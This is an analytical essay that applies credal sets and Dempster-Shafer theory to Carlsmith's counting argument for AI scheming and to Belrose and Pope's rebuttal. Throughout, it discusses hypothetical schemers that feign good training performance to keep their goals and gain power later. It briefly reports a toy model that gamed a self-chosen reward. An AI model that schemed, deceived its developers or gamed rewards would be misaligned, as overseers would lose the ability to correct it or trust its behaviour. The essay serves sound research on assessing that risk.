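# Imprecise Probability and the Counting Argument for AI Scheming

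## The counting argument for scheming and the measure it needs

Scheming means that an AI performs well in training to gain power later, in pursuit of goals that extend beyond the training episode. Such an AI would behave well for as long as its developers could still correct it, so they would find it hard to tell from an AI with the goals they intended. The counting argument is one of the main reasons offered for expecting training to produce schemers. Its premise is that a great many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while only a few would lead it to do well in training for any other reason. Turning this premise into a probability requires assigning a weight to each possible goal, and there is no agreement on the weights.

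Imprecise probability is the part of statistics and philosophy that deals with this kind of problem. Researchers in the field replace the single probability measure with a set of measures, then examine what the measures agree on and how much they differ. So far there has been little contact between this work and the debate about scheming, though people in that debate have come close to its ideas more than once.

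### What training selects

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Developers usually train one by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They run the network on a small random batch of examples, score the result, calculate which direction of change in each parameter would improve the score, and shift every parameter slightly in that direction. They then repeat the process with new batches, and a very large model may go through more than a million of these updates. Much of the literature on scheming calls the score "reward", whatever form it takes. Developers don't write goals into the network by hand, so any goals the finished network pursues result from these updates.

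Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), written while he was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is a book-length treatment of the subject, and most of the later debate responds to it. On his account, SGD selects for high reward, but this can't fully explain which network training produces, because many different networks may earn the same reward on the same training data and still behave differently elsewhere. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process end up with one of these networks rather than another.

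A property such as simplicity could therefore affect what SGD selects in two ways. It might matter only through reward, because a simpler goal takes up fewer parameters and leaves more free for earning reward. Or it might be an extra criterion that SGD selects for in addition to reward. Carlsmith cites epoch-wise double descent as a possible sign of extra criteria. In this effect, a network reaches zero training error while still doing badly on new data, then starts doing well on new data with further training. Training error can't explain the improvement, since it was already zero. One diagnosis is that the inductive biases needed longer to take effect.

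### Four kinds of model that get high reward

Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within an episode. (An episode, for Carlsmith, is the stretch of time over which training actually presses the model to optimise, which can be longer than the unit that developers call by that name.) He distinguishes four classes of model that could do well:

- A *training saint* wants the thing that the developers reward, here gold coins in the episode.
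- A *misgeneralized non-training-gamer* wants something else, but something that goes along with gold coins so closely that pursuing it earns the reward anyway. It isn't thinking about the training process at all.
- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* understands that it is in training and wants the reward for its own sake.
- A *schemer* also understands that it is in training and also goes for the reward, but only because doing well now should bring power later, to itself or to other AIs.

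Carlsmith thinks models from any of these classes can be misaligned and dangerous. He singles out schemers because they have the strongest motive to hide what they want and might work against human efforts to control later AI systems.

To scheme, a model must understand its own situation, care about what happens after the episode, and expect that going for reward now will serve those later concerns. The usual reason given for this expectation is goal-guarding. SGD changes models that perform badly, so a model that performs well keeps its goals and may one day have the power to pursue them. Carlsmith considers both steps uncertain, because SGD keeps adjusting a model that performs well, so its goals may drift anyway, and the model may never gain that power. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed and situationally aware model, somewhat better than human,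 that developers train with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He describes the figure as a gut estimate with no quantitative model behind it.

### The argument step by step

The counting argument begins after selection for reward has done its work, so every candidate already performs well. In Carlsmith's presentation it goes roughly like this:

1. To get high reward without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal.
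2. To get high reward by scheming, a model can have any of a very wide range of goals, as long as they reach beyond the episode and scheming is a good way to serve them.
3. So there are more schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, SGD will probably select a schemer.

The gold coin example shows why non-schemers' goals are so constrained. A training saint has to value gold coins in the episode, a reward seeker has to value reward in the episode, and a misgeneralized model has to value something that nearly always occurs with gold coins. In contrast, one schemer might want to cover the Moon in solar panels by 2200, and another might want to preserve every species of beetle. Their goals have nothing to do with coins or with each other, but if they understand their situation, both have the same reason to pick up gold coins today.

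The count depends heavily on the proviso that scheming is a good strategy. Some accounts of why an AI would scheme work only if the AI has rather particular values, such as a wish to survive even if its values change, or a wish for AIs in general to gain power. On those accounts, the range of schemer goals is much narrower, so the count is smaller. The range stays wide on accounts in which AIs with very different values coordinate with each other.

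Carlsmith compares the counting argument with an obviously bad argument that nobody will ever build a car because almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car. The car argument ignores the fact that engineers choose the arrangement. The counting argument is stronger because it counts only the models that remain after training has selected for reward. But it still assumes that nothing else in training selects strongly against schemers.

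Carlsmith also thinks that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some form of this argument, including parts that look independent. For example, the claim that schemers can have simpler goals is true, if it is true, because they have so many goals to choose from. The worry that some schemer goal will lie close to whatever goal a model has when it first understands its situation also depends on schemer goals being common. A flaw in the counting would therefore affect much of the case for expecting schemers.

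### From a count to a measure

The space of possible goals seems to be infinite, as Carlsmith notes in passing, so "more" in this argument has to be defined by a measure rather than a count. A measure gives each set of goals a size, and the sizes of separate sets add up. In a probability measure, the whole space has size 1. In this report, a goal measure is a probability measure over the goals that a trained AI might have, restricted to goals that earn high reward.

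Finite precision partly avoids the infinity. A real computer stores each parameter with finite precision, so the number of possible networks is finite and can be counted. But the count is of networks, and many networks can share one goal. Some goals may be shared by vastly more networks than others, so weighting all networks equally can mean weighting goals very unequally.

Even a finite list of goals supplies only half of what a probability needs. Let R, the count ratio, be the number of schemer goals for each non-schemer goal. Let $w_S$ be the average probability of a single schemer goal and $w_N$ the average probability of a single non-schemer goal. Then (the notation is not Carlsmith's, but the arithmetic is elementary)

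$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})} = R \times \frac{w_S}{w_N}.$$

Let R be the number of schemer goals divided by the number of non-schemer goals. If the average probability of a goal is the same in both groups, the probability of a schemer is R/(R+1), or about 91% when R = 10. If the average non-schemer goal is ten times as probable as the average schemer goal, the same R gives even odds. The premises of the counting argument bear on R but not on the ratio of these average probabilities.

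### Strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith calls the direct inference from "schemers are more numerous" to "SGD probably selects a schemer" the *strict counting argument*, and he doesn't rely on it. He considers two ways to defend it. The first supposes that all the individual models earn the same reward and do equally well by SGD's inductive biases, so that SGD is equally likely to select any of them. This is a factual claim about training, and he doubts it because the classes differ in ways that could matter. For instance, a schemer has to use some of its computation to work out when to behave. The second grants that SGD favours some models over others, but assigns them all equal probability because we don't know which ones it favours.

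An appeal to ignorance is ambiguous, because one can be ignorant about whole classes of models as well as about individual models. Carlsmith compares this to predicting where a man called Bob will eat without knowing whether he prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food. There may be ten Chinese restaurants in his area for every Mexican one, but if Bob likes Mexican food better, he may well just go to a Mexican restaurant. This suggests spreading the probability over cuisines instead of restaurants. Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants still matters somewhat, because more restaurants of one kind means more variation in quality and so a better chance of an outstanding one, but he has no formula for how much it should matter. He adds that SGD might easily overcome even an enormous count ratio if schemers were at some disadvantage in training.

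The *hazy counting argument* does move Carlsmith. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantive weight unless there is a strong story about why training would avoid them all. The number of goals still matters here. Carlsmith notes that a model might in principle seek reward because it wants the laboratory staff who built it to get raises. Nobody gives that possibility substantive weight merely for lack of a story against it, because only one peculiar goal leads there. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and says he would love a better way to split it into parts. He also wonders whether it moves him mostly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

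### The principle of indifference

The rule behind the plea of ignorance is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome unless there is reason to think that some are more likely than others. Applying it requires a list of outcomes, and the outcomes of the same situation can be listed in many ways.

Suppose exactly 100 goals earn high reward, and 97 of them belong to schemers. The training saint, the misgeneralized model and the reward seeker have one each.

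| Outcomes treated as equally likely | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| The 100 individual goals | 0.97 |
| The four classes of model | 0.25 |
| "Schemer" and "not a schemer" | 0.50 |

Each row is a correct application of the principle to the same facts. The principle doesn't determine which row is right, and a person who knows nothing about SGD has no other way to choose.

Moving to a continuous space doesn't solve the problem. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post of May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord perpendicular to the radius there gives 1/2. Choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. Each method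 samples uniformly, but over a different set. The post suggests that a "random" AI goal is underspecified in the same way until someone describes the process that selects it.

### Belrose and Pope's objection

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) build their case on this weakness. They point out that coins and dice obey the principle of indifference only because people make them that way. Even with dice, the principle fails under a finer description. If every resting orientation were equally likely, dice would often end up balanced on a corner. Philosophers have mostly responded to such paradoxes by giving up the principle. Michael Huemer keeps it but restricts it to variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope argue that an AI's goals still wouldn't qualify, because a goal summarises behaviour and is not a hidden cause of it. They also offer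 a parody argument, in which the same style of counting leads to the false prediction that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new.

They think the hazy version is no better, because it applies indifference to an ill-defined collection of "ways" in which a model could develop. They assign very low credence, perhaps 0.1% or less, to scheming emerging spontaneously.

As a criticism of the strict version this seems right. In the made-up case the figure of 0.97 comes from a choice of list, and the argument contains no defence of that choice. The 0.1% is another matter. Someone who throws out the principle of indifference has lost one route to a high probability and has not thereby gained a route to a low one. For that, Belrose and Pope need positive evidence that SGD's inductive biases work against schemers. They do sketch some, for example that networks lean towards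 functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to switch behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue. But evidence of that kind would do its work whatever one thought of indifference. (They also describe non-schemers as benign by definition, which is not how Carlsmith draws the line. Three of his four classes are non-schemers, and he thinks all three can be dangerous.)

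Carlsmith made much the same point in a reply to the essay. He separates arguments that posit a particular bias in SGD, such as a bias towards simplicity, from arguments meant to be agnostic about what SGD favours, and puts the hazy counting argument in the second group. If there is good evidence about SGD's biases, he is happy to let it settle the question and to give counting arguments less attention. Without such evidence, he asks what else a person should do but count. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and a single Indian one. Carlsmith's intuition is that Chinese deserves a substantial probability, and he would find it strange to be confident of anything else. Learning that Bob went golfing last week, in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, shouldn't change this much, because it shows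 that counting options can mislead about Bob but doesn't show what he likes to eat.

He also asks for an alternative account of ordinary cases. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer, it is natural to start by suspecting each of them slightly. One of the essay's authors replied that a detective has a reason to divide the possibilities by person, because what matters is convicting the right person and sparing the innocent. There is no comparable reason to divide up goals in any particular way.

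That answer looks correct to me as far as it goes, but it leaves Carlsmith's question standing.

Someone who is agnostic about what SGD favours has no more reason to adopt the uniform measure over goals than the uniform measure over classes. To represent that agnosticism accurately, they may need to keep both measures, along with others.

### "For all measures that seem reasonable"

In the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one reader compared counting arguments to a lottery. Most tickets lose, so any given ticket will probably lose, and this reasoning is sound because every ticket has the same chance. The reader did not see what counting still added if goals have unequal chances, say because simpler ones are likelier. Another commenter replied that one multiplies the number by the relative probability, which is the odds formula above in words, and agreed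 that an argument of this kind always needs some measure. The commenter also claimed, more boldly, that "for all measures that seem reasonable", or that anyone can define reasonably well, AIs end up caring about things other than human values.

The strict counting argument needs one particular measure to be correct. The commenter's claim concerns a set of measures and holds if it is true under every one of them. But "seem reasonable" is not a rule for deciding which measures belong in the set. The claim is also about misalignment, which is much broader than scheming. A reward-on-the-episode seeker doesn't share human values but isn't a schemer, so every measure in the set could give nearly all its weight to misaligned goals, while the measures differ widely in how much they give to schemers.

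The word "all" also matters. In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a commenter defended the weaker claim that friendly goals are rare in *almost any* space one might sample from. The post's author replied that this was just a counting argument about counting arguments. The reply is fair, because "almost any" requires a measure over the measures, and choosing that measure raises the original difficulty again. A claim about every member of a set avoids this problem, but the set must be stated.

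Three questions then replace the search for the right measure. The first is which claims about scheming are true under every measure in the set. If the set contains only the three measures from the table, one such claim is that the probability of a schemer is at least 0.25. The second is how far apart the lowest and highest probabilities are. In the table they are 0.25 and 0.97, a range that includes both Carlsmith's estimate and near-certainty. The third is whether evidence about the number of goals still affects the probabilities. If the made-up case had 9,997 schemer goals instead of 97, the highest probability would rise from 0.97 to 0.9997, but the lowest would stay at 0.25.

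## Sets of probability measures and how to read them

The three measures in the made-up case give a schemer probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.97. Together they make up a small credal set, which is a set of probability measures over the same possibilities, all of which a person treats as admissible. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. For a credal set $\mathcal{P}$ and an event A, the lower and upper probabilities are

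$$\underline{P}(A) = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \sup_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(A).$$

The infimum is the largest number that no member's probability falls below, and the supremum is the smallest number that no member's probability exceeds. In a finite set they are the lowest and highest probabilities. An infinite set may have no lowest probability. For example, if a set contains every measure that gives a schemer a probability above 0.25, the infimum is 0.25 even though no member gives exactly that value.

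The upper probability of A is 1 minus the lower probability of not-A. In the made-up case, the interval for a schemer is 0.25 to 0.97, so the interval for a non-schemer is 0.03 to 0.75. The two lower probabilities add up to 0.28, whereas under a single measure they would add up to 1.

### Three urns

In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder presents the usual case for using a set of probability measures instead of one well-chosen measure, with an example adapted from Bradley. Someone draws a marble at random from each of three urns, which hold a hundred marbles each. The first urn has fifty black and fifty white marbles. The second has only black and white marbles, in an unknown ratio. Nothing is known about the colours in the third. The problem is to say how probable a black marble is from each urn.

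For the half-black urn, the probability of drawing black is 0.5. For the urn with the unknown ratio, the principle of indifference also gives 0.5, but this number rests on ignorance. For the urn with unknown colours, the principle gives 0.5 if the outcomes are listed as "black" and "not black", and 1/11 if they are listed as the eleven basic colour terms of English. The schemer probabilities in the table also depend on how the outcomes are listed.

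The philosopher James Joyce concludes that a better way of choosing the list wouldn't help, because the mistake is demanding a single number at all. The evidence about the half-black urn justifies a precise 0.5, but any precise number for the other two would amount to acting on evidence that nobody has. A set of probability measures can show this difference. Every member gives 0.5 for the half-black urn, but the members can disagree about the urn with the unknown ratio, perhaps anywhere from 0 to 1.

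The goals of a trained AI look most like the urn with unknown colours, since people disagree even on how to list them. People also disagree about how closely the set has to match the evidence, and Vallinder goes on to argue against a strict version of Joyce's view. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, rejects sets altogether, mainly because they cause trouble for decisions.

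### Convexity

A credal set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. A mixture of p and q is λp + (1 − λ)q, with λ between 0 and 1. For example, an equal mixture of two measures that assign a schemer probabilities of 0.25 and 0.97 assigns it 0.61. If the set includes all the mixtures, the probabilities of a schemer fill the whole interval from the lowest to the highest, instead of only three points on it.

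*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which applies credal sets to the theory of regulation, defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of probability measures ("closed" means that the set includes its boundary). *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) reports that this is the usual definition but not the only one.

For most purposes, it makes no difference whether the set is convex. A mixture never gives an event a probability outside the range of the measures it mixes, so the lower and upper probabilities stay the same. This also holds after conditioning on evidence, because a mixture's conditional probability is a weighted average of its components' conditional probabilities. Independence is the exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example that is easy to adapt to scheming. Let X and Y be the events that two separately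 trained AIs turn out to be schemers. Under one measure each event has probability 1/3, under another each has probability 2/3, and both measures treat the events as independent. The even mixture gives each event probability 1/2 but gives the pair 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. Anyone who requires convexity must therefore give up the claim that the two events are independent under every measure in the set.

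### Learning from evidence

The standard rule for learning is to condition every member separately. After learning E, the new set is

$$\mathcal{P}(\cdot \mid E) = \{\, p(\cdot \mid E) : p \in \mathcal{P},\ p(E) > 0 \,\}.$$

Suppose developers establish that an AI isn't a misgeneralized non-training-gamer. In the made-up case, each measure then gives that class probability 0 and scales up the rest. The measure that splits evenly between "schemer" and "not a schemer" doesn't specify how to divide the non-schemer half, so assume that each of the three non-schemer classes starts with a third of it.

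| Outcomes treated as equally likely | Schemer, before | Probability of the evidence | Schemer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 individual goals | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| The four classes of model | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| "Schemer" and "not a schemer" | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The interval moves from 0.25–0.97 to 0.33–0.98. The last row also shows why a credal set has to consist of complete measures. If we know only that a member assigns probability 0.5 to a schemer, we can't work out what probability it should assign after the evidence.

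The rule drops members that assigned the evidence probability 0, since conditioning isn't defined for them, and keeps every other member, however low a probability it assigned to the evidence. Vallinder mentions two other ways to handle the probability-0 members, which are banning them from the start or treating conditional probability as basic.

### The unanimity reading

On the standard reading, whatever is true of every probability measure in the set is true of the person whose beliefs the set represents. Mahtani illustrates this in *Imprecise Probabilities* with the chance of snow in London. If no measure gives snow on a certain New Year's Day a probability above 0.4, the person's confidence in it is no more than 0.4. If every measure gives snow on New Year's Day a higher probability than snow on Midsummer's Day, the person is more confident of snow on New Year's Day. If the measures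 rank two events differently, the question of which one the person thinks more probable may have no answer.

According to Vallinder, a person is determinately more confident of A than of B only if p(A) > p(B) for each p in the set. If some measures make A more probable and others make B more probable, it is indeterminate which the person regards as more likely.

This is a demanding standard. In the three-measure set, before any evidence arrives, it is indeterminate whether a schemer is more likely than a non-schemer. A schemer is not even determinately more likely than a training saint, because the measure over the four classes gives each of them 0.25. The set supports only the weaker claim that a schemer is at least as likely as a training saint.

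### What the interval leaves out

A set of probability measures can contain information that its lower and upper probabilities do not. In the following made-up example, the set consists of the measures P1 and P2, and Q is a measure outside it.

| Measure | Schemer | Reward-seeker | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| P2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Q (not in the set) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

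The probability of a schemer ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, and that of a reward-seeker from 0.2 to 0.4. These intervals overlap, so the intervals alone don't show which is more likely. But the schemer is more likely under both P1 and P2, and under every mixture of them. Non-overlapping intervals are sufficient for a determinate ranking but not necessary.

Even a full list of intervals wouldn't recover the ranking. Q ranks the reward-seeker first, yet it stays within the bounds that P1 and P2 set for every event that can be formed from the three outcomes.

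Under both P1 and P2, the odds of a schemer against a reward-seeker are 3 to 2. If developers learned that the AI was one or the other, the probability of a schemer would therefore be exactly 0.6 under every member of the set, although neither hypothesis had a precise probability before.

### One unknown number, or no number

A credal set is easy to mistake for a probability over probabilities. Someone might attach a weight to each measure in the set, for instance a third to each of the three measures in the made-up case. The weighted average for a schemer is then about 0.57. If that average is what the person goes on to use, they have a single measure again and the set was only a step in computing it. The weights also need a justification, and equal weights are just the principle of indifference applied one level up. (Whether one should average anyway when forced to act is a question about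 decisions.)

*Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (Levi 1985) distinguishes two ways to read a set of probability functions. On what Levi calls the black box reading, a person has, or is committed to, one precise credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) but can't say exactly what it is. The set then lists rival hypotheses about that credence, only one of which is true. Levi calls this imprecision. On the reading he prefers, several probability functions are permissible at once, and there is no hidden precise credence to find. He calls this indeterminacy and stresses that it can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence doesn't warrant a definite number, rather than from confusion.

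The name "imprecise probability" now covers both cases, which is unfortunate.

Carlsmith's 25% for scheming could well be imprecise in Levi's sense. If he has a settled degree of confidence and reports it roughly, careful questions about bets might show that it's closer to 22%. Someone who is agnostic about what SGD favours has no settled number for such questions to uncover. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) make the same point in general in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, where they say that further elicitation can sharpen an imprecise probability but not an indeterminate one. They add that both can be present at once, when someone reports indeterminate beliefs inaccurately.

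The two readings can also differ on which choices are rational. Levi illustrates this with a problem from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single credence justifies both preferences. If red is more probable than black, then "red or yellow" is more probable than "black or yellow", because yellow adds the same probability to both. Being unsure of one's own credence doesn't help, since no candidate for it justifies both preferences either. But if the probability of black is indeterminate between 0 and 2/3, each of the two choices is best under some permissible measure, and Levi sees nothing irrational in making both.

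The existence of a true ratio or frequency doesn't settle which reading applies. The urn with the unknown ratio has a definite ratio, and a given way of training AIs may likewise produce schemers at a definite frequency. Someone who knows nothing about that frequency can still have indeterminate beliefs about whether the next AI will be a schemer.

If 0.25 is too exact to be a credence, it may also be too exact to be the lower bound of a set. One could move to sets of sets, but the same objection would apply at every level. Jon Williamson argues that this is a reason to stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on practical grounds that one should add only as many levels as the problem requires. That seems good enough for the counting argument, since a set is about the simplest thing that keeps the choice of measure open.

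### Belief and Plausibility in AI risk

The closest published use of these ideas in assessing AI risk is *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a policy brief on AI catastrophe in general from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers yield two numbers. Belief measures the strength of the evidence in favour, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against.

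Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. An observer has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, since only one face certainly has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, since up to four faces could have one. Someone who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces seen.

The brief applies this to a real disagreement. One study found that a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001, while a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics' Plausibility were about 0.5 and the concerned group's nearly 1. Their whole disagreement would then be about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is and how much is unknown. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups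 the extra questions needed to confirm it.

These numbers come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which assigns probability to sets of outcomes as well as to single outcomes. For the die, 1/6 goes to "star", 2/6 to "blank", and the remaining 3/6 to "star or blank", with no instruction on how to divide it. Dividing it in every possible way gives probabilities of a star from 1/6 to 4/6. So in this case Belief and Plausibility equal the lower and upper probabilities of a credal set.

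The two theories differ in other cases. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, notes that every Belief function corresponds to a convex set of measures, but that many convex sets correspond to no Belief function. Suppose all one knows about three exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, is that none has a probability above 1/2. A credal set can represent this, but a Belief function cannot, because each pair of outcomes would need a Belief of 1/2 with nothing assigned to any single outcome. The three pairs would then add up to 1.5, when the total must be 1.

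Lohn warns that it is "tempting" to read Belief and Plausibility as bounds on a probability, and that conflicting evidence can break this reading. The made-up case of P1 and P2 shows a related break when evidence arrives. Its lower and upper probabilities do fit a Dempster-Shafer assignment:

- 0.3 to "schemer"
- 0.2 to "reward-seeker"
- 0.3 to "schemer or anything else"
- 0.2 to "reward-seeker or anything else"

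Suppose developers learn that the AI isn't a reward-seeker. Dempster's rule, the theory's usual way of updating, discards the 0.2 on "reward-seeker", moves the last 0.2 to "anything else" and rescales. "Schemer" then has a Belief of 0.375 and a Plausibility of 0.75. Conditioning P1 also gives 0.375, but conditioning P2 gives 1, which is above the Plausibility even though P2 is an admissible measure. Kyburg, in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, proves that in general, intervals from Dempster's rule always lie inside those from conditioning every member of the set, and can be strictly narrower.

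The result of combining experts' opinions depends on the rule used. Lohn takes two experts who put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20% and admit no ignorance. A credal set containing both opinions gives the interval from 0.15 to 0.20. Dempster's rule treats the opinions as independent evidence and, because both weigh against a catastrophe, gives about 0.04 for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn concedes that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming.

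Pearl raises a more basic doubt. He interprets Belief in a claim as the probability that the available evidence proves it, and asks why we should usually want that instead of the probability that the claim is true. This matters for the hazy counting argument, which gives weight to scheming because no strong story rules it out. On that evidence, scheming would have a Plausibility near 1 and a Belief near 0, but so would Carlsmith's example of a model that seeks reward so that the lab staff get raises, since no strong story rules that out either. The much larger number of schemer goals would make no difference. It can make a difference in a credal set if the set's members give more weight to larger groups of goals.

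## Which measures over AI goals belong in the set

The credal set in the made-up case has three members because its table listed the outcomes in three ways. Applying the method to real AIs requires deciding which measures to admit, and every later result depends on that decision. A set that contains only the uniform measure over individual goals reproduces the strict counting argument. If the set contains every possible measure, nothing follows about how likely scheming is.

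### Matching the set to the evidence

James Joyce proposes that a rational person's set should contain all and only the credence functions compatible with the person's total evidence at the time, a rule Vallinder calls the Evidence Grounding Thesis. "Only" excludes functions that conflict with the evidence, but "all" is more demanding, because it forbids leaving out a function just because it seems far-fetched.

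The rule has no content without an account of compatibility. In 2010, the philosopher Roger White explained compatibility in terms of objective chances. On his Chance Grounding Thesis, only known chances justify a sharp credence. Without them, a person's credences should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. The thesis gives 0.5 for the urn with fifty black marbles and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the urn with the unknown ratio.

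Joyce found a case in which White's thesis goes wrong. An urn holds coins of unknown bias, but for each coin that lands heads with chance α, there is another that lands heads with chance 1 − α. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it. Its chance of heads could be anything, so White's thesis would give the whole interval. But the pairing of the coins makes heads and tails equally likely, and the right credence is exactly 0.5. Vallinder repairs the thesis by letting the evidence constrain how a person weights the possible chances. Each member of the set then has the form

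$$c(H) = \int_0^1 x\, f(x)\, dx,$$

where x is a possible chance of heads and f is a probability density over those chances. The set contains one such credence for every f that satisfies the constraints from the evidence. In Joyce's case f has to be symmetrical around 1/2, and every symmetrical f gives 0.5.

The repair matters for goals because it separates chances from credences. Suppose that half the coins in such an urn land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. No coin has a 0.5 chance of heads, yet 0.5 is the only credence that fits the evidence about a coin drawn at random. Similarly, someone who has no idea which goals training favours might spread credence evenly over all of them, even while sure that it strongly favours some. (Carlsmith considers this as the second of two defences of the strict counting argument.) Showing that training doesn't pick goals uniformly therefore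 refutes a hypothesis about training, but doesn't by itself remove the uniform measure from the set. To remove it, the evidence must rule out every weighting of the remaining chance hypotheses that averages to the uniform measure.

Some evidence seems to bear on credences without bearing on objective chances. Vallinder considers whether a friend who loves spicy food will eat phaal, an extremely hot curry, tonight. A credence of 0.001 looks too low and 0.9 too high, though hardly anyone thinks dinner plans have objective chances. If that is right, a rule about chances can only partly determine which measures are compatible with the evidence, and informed judgement has to do the rest.

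### What chance means for a training run

The natural meaning of "chance" here is a frequency over repeated training runs. Every run uses the same recipe, meaning the same starting model, data, rewards and number of updates, but random parts vary, such as the answers the model happens to sample while it trains. The chance of a goal under this recipe is the long-run share of runs that end with a model pursuing it.

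Researchers can observe such variation directly in small models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a two-billion-parameter chat model 60 times, letting it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Every run used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, but the question about the reward had one of two wordings. Some of the resulting models claimed to have human-like feelings, one talked like a Party loyalist, and another collected reward by declaring its own draft complete and well structured. Sorting the 60 models into types would give a rough estimate of the chance of each type. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and a model that sets its own reward can probably drift further than most. But for this training recipe, the runs rule out any measure that puts all the weight on a single outcome.

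Nobody can make the same tally for scheming. That would require running an expensive training recipe many times, then reliably identifying the schemers among the trained models, even though schemers behave as if they weren't scheming. So people still have only hypotheses about the frequency.

The frequency also has to describe the training recipe, not a finished model. Vallinder points out that on the standard view, a past event has a chance of either 0 or 1. An AI that already exists either is a schemer or isn't, so its chance of being one is 0 or 1. If nothing is known about how likely a schemer was beforehand, some weighting of those two chances gives any credence, and the interval runs from 0 to 1. Narrowing it requires knowledge about training runs of that kind.

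### How to build a goal measure

The simplest candidate gives the same weight to every goal on a list, but this requires choosing how finely to divide the goals. The made-up case had 97 schemer goals and three others, so the probability of a schemer was 0.97. If each schemer goal comes in ten versions with different deadlines, there are 970 schemer goals out of 973, and the probability rises to about 0.997. Dividing the non-schemer goals more finely, for example by whether a training saint that wants gold coins also wants chipped ones, lowers it again. Each level of detail, or grain, has its own uniform measure, and facts about training don't obviously favour one grain.

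A uniform distribution over model classes has the same problem. With Carlsmith's four classes, a schemer has probability 0.25. But according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the assumptions that make reward-seekers plausible also make a variety of similar motives plausible, which Redwood groups together as fitness-seeking. Splitting Carlsmith's reward-seeker class into three kinds of fitness-seeker gives six classes and lowers the probability of a schemer to about 0.17.

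A third construction makes weight fall with description length. If the shortest description of goal g in some fixed language takes L(g) bits, the goal's weight is proportional to

$$2^{-L(g)},$$

so each extra bit halves it. In the made-up case there are about 32 schemer goals for each non-schemer goal. If every schemer goal takes five bits more to describe than every non-schemer goal, each has 1/32 of the weight, and the probability of a schemer comes out at 0.50. If the schemer goals are the shorter ones, the probability is above 0.97.

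Belrose and Pope object that "simplicity" is too ambiguous to define a measure over AI goals. If the language used to describe goals is one that gives likely goals short descriptions, then "simpler" just means "likelier", and the measure adds no information. If the language is chosen some other way, one still has to explain why training would favor goals that have short descriptions in it.

Measures can also differ in what they penalize. One commenter on their essay distinguished the Solomonoff prior, which penalizes only a program's length, from a speed prior, which also penalizes running time. Schemers get less weight under a speed prior because a deceiver needs extra computation to keep track of both the truth and its story, although the commenter suspected that the difference might be tiny. Redwood's description of reward-seeking as a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental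 reasoning also suggests that schemers would get less weight, since a schemer has to work out why the reward is worth having before it pursues it, and a reward-seeker can skip that step.

A fourth construction uses shares of parameter space. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) illustrates it with guess and check, which draws a network's parameters at random, keeps the network only if it makes no training errors, and repeats. When the draws are uniform, the share of networks kept is proportional to the volume of parameter space that fits the data perfectly. For comparison, a random yes-or-no function fits n training examples with probability 1/2ⁿ. Sorting the surviving networks by goal and taking each goal's share would give a goal measure. This measure has a definite value for scheming, but nobody knows the value because nobody can do the sorting.

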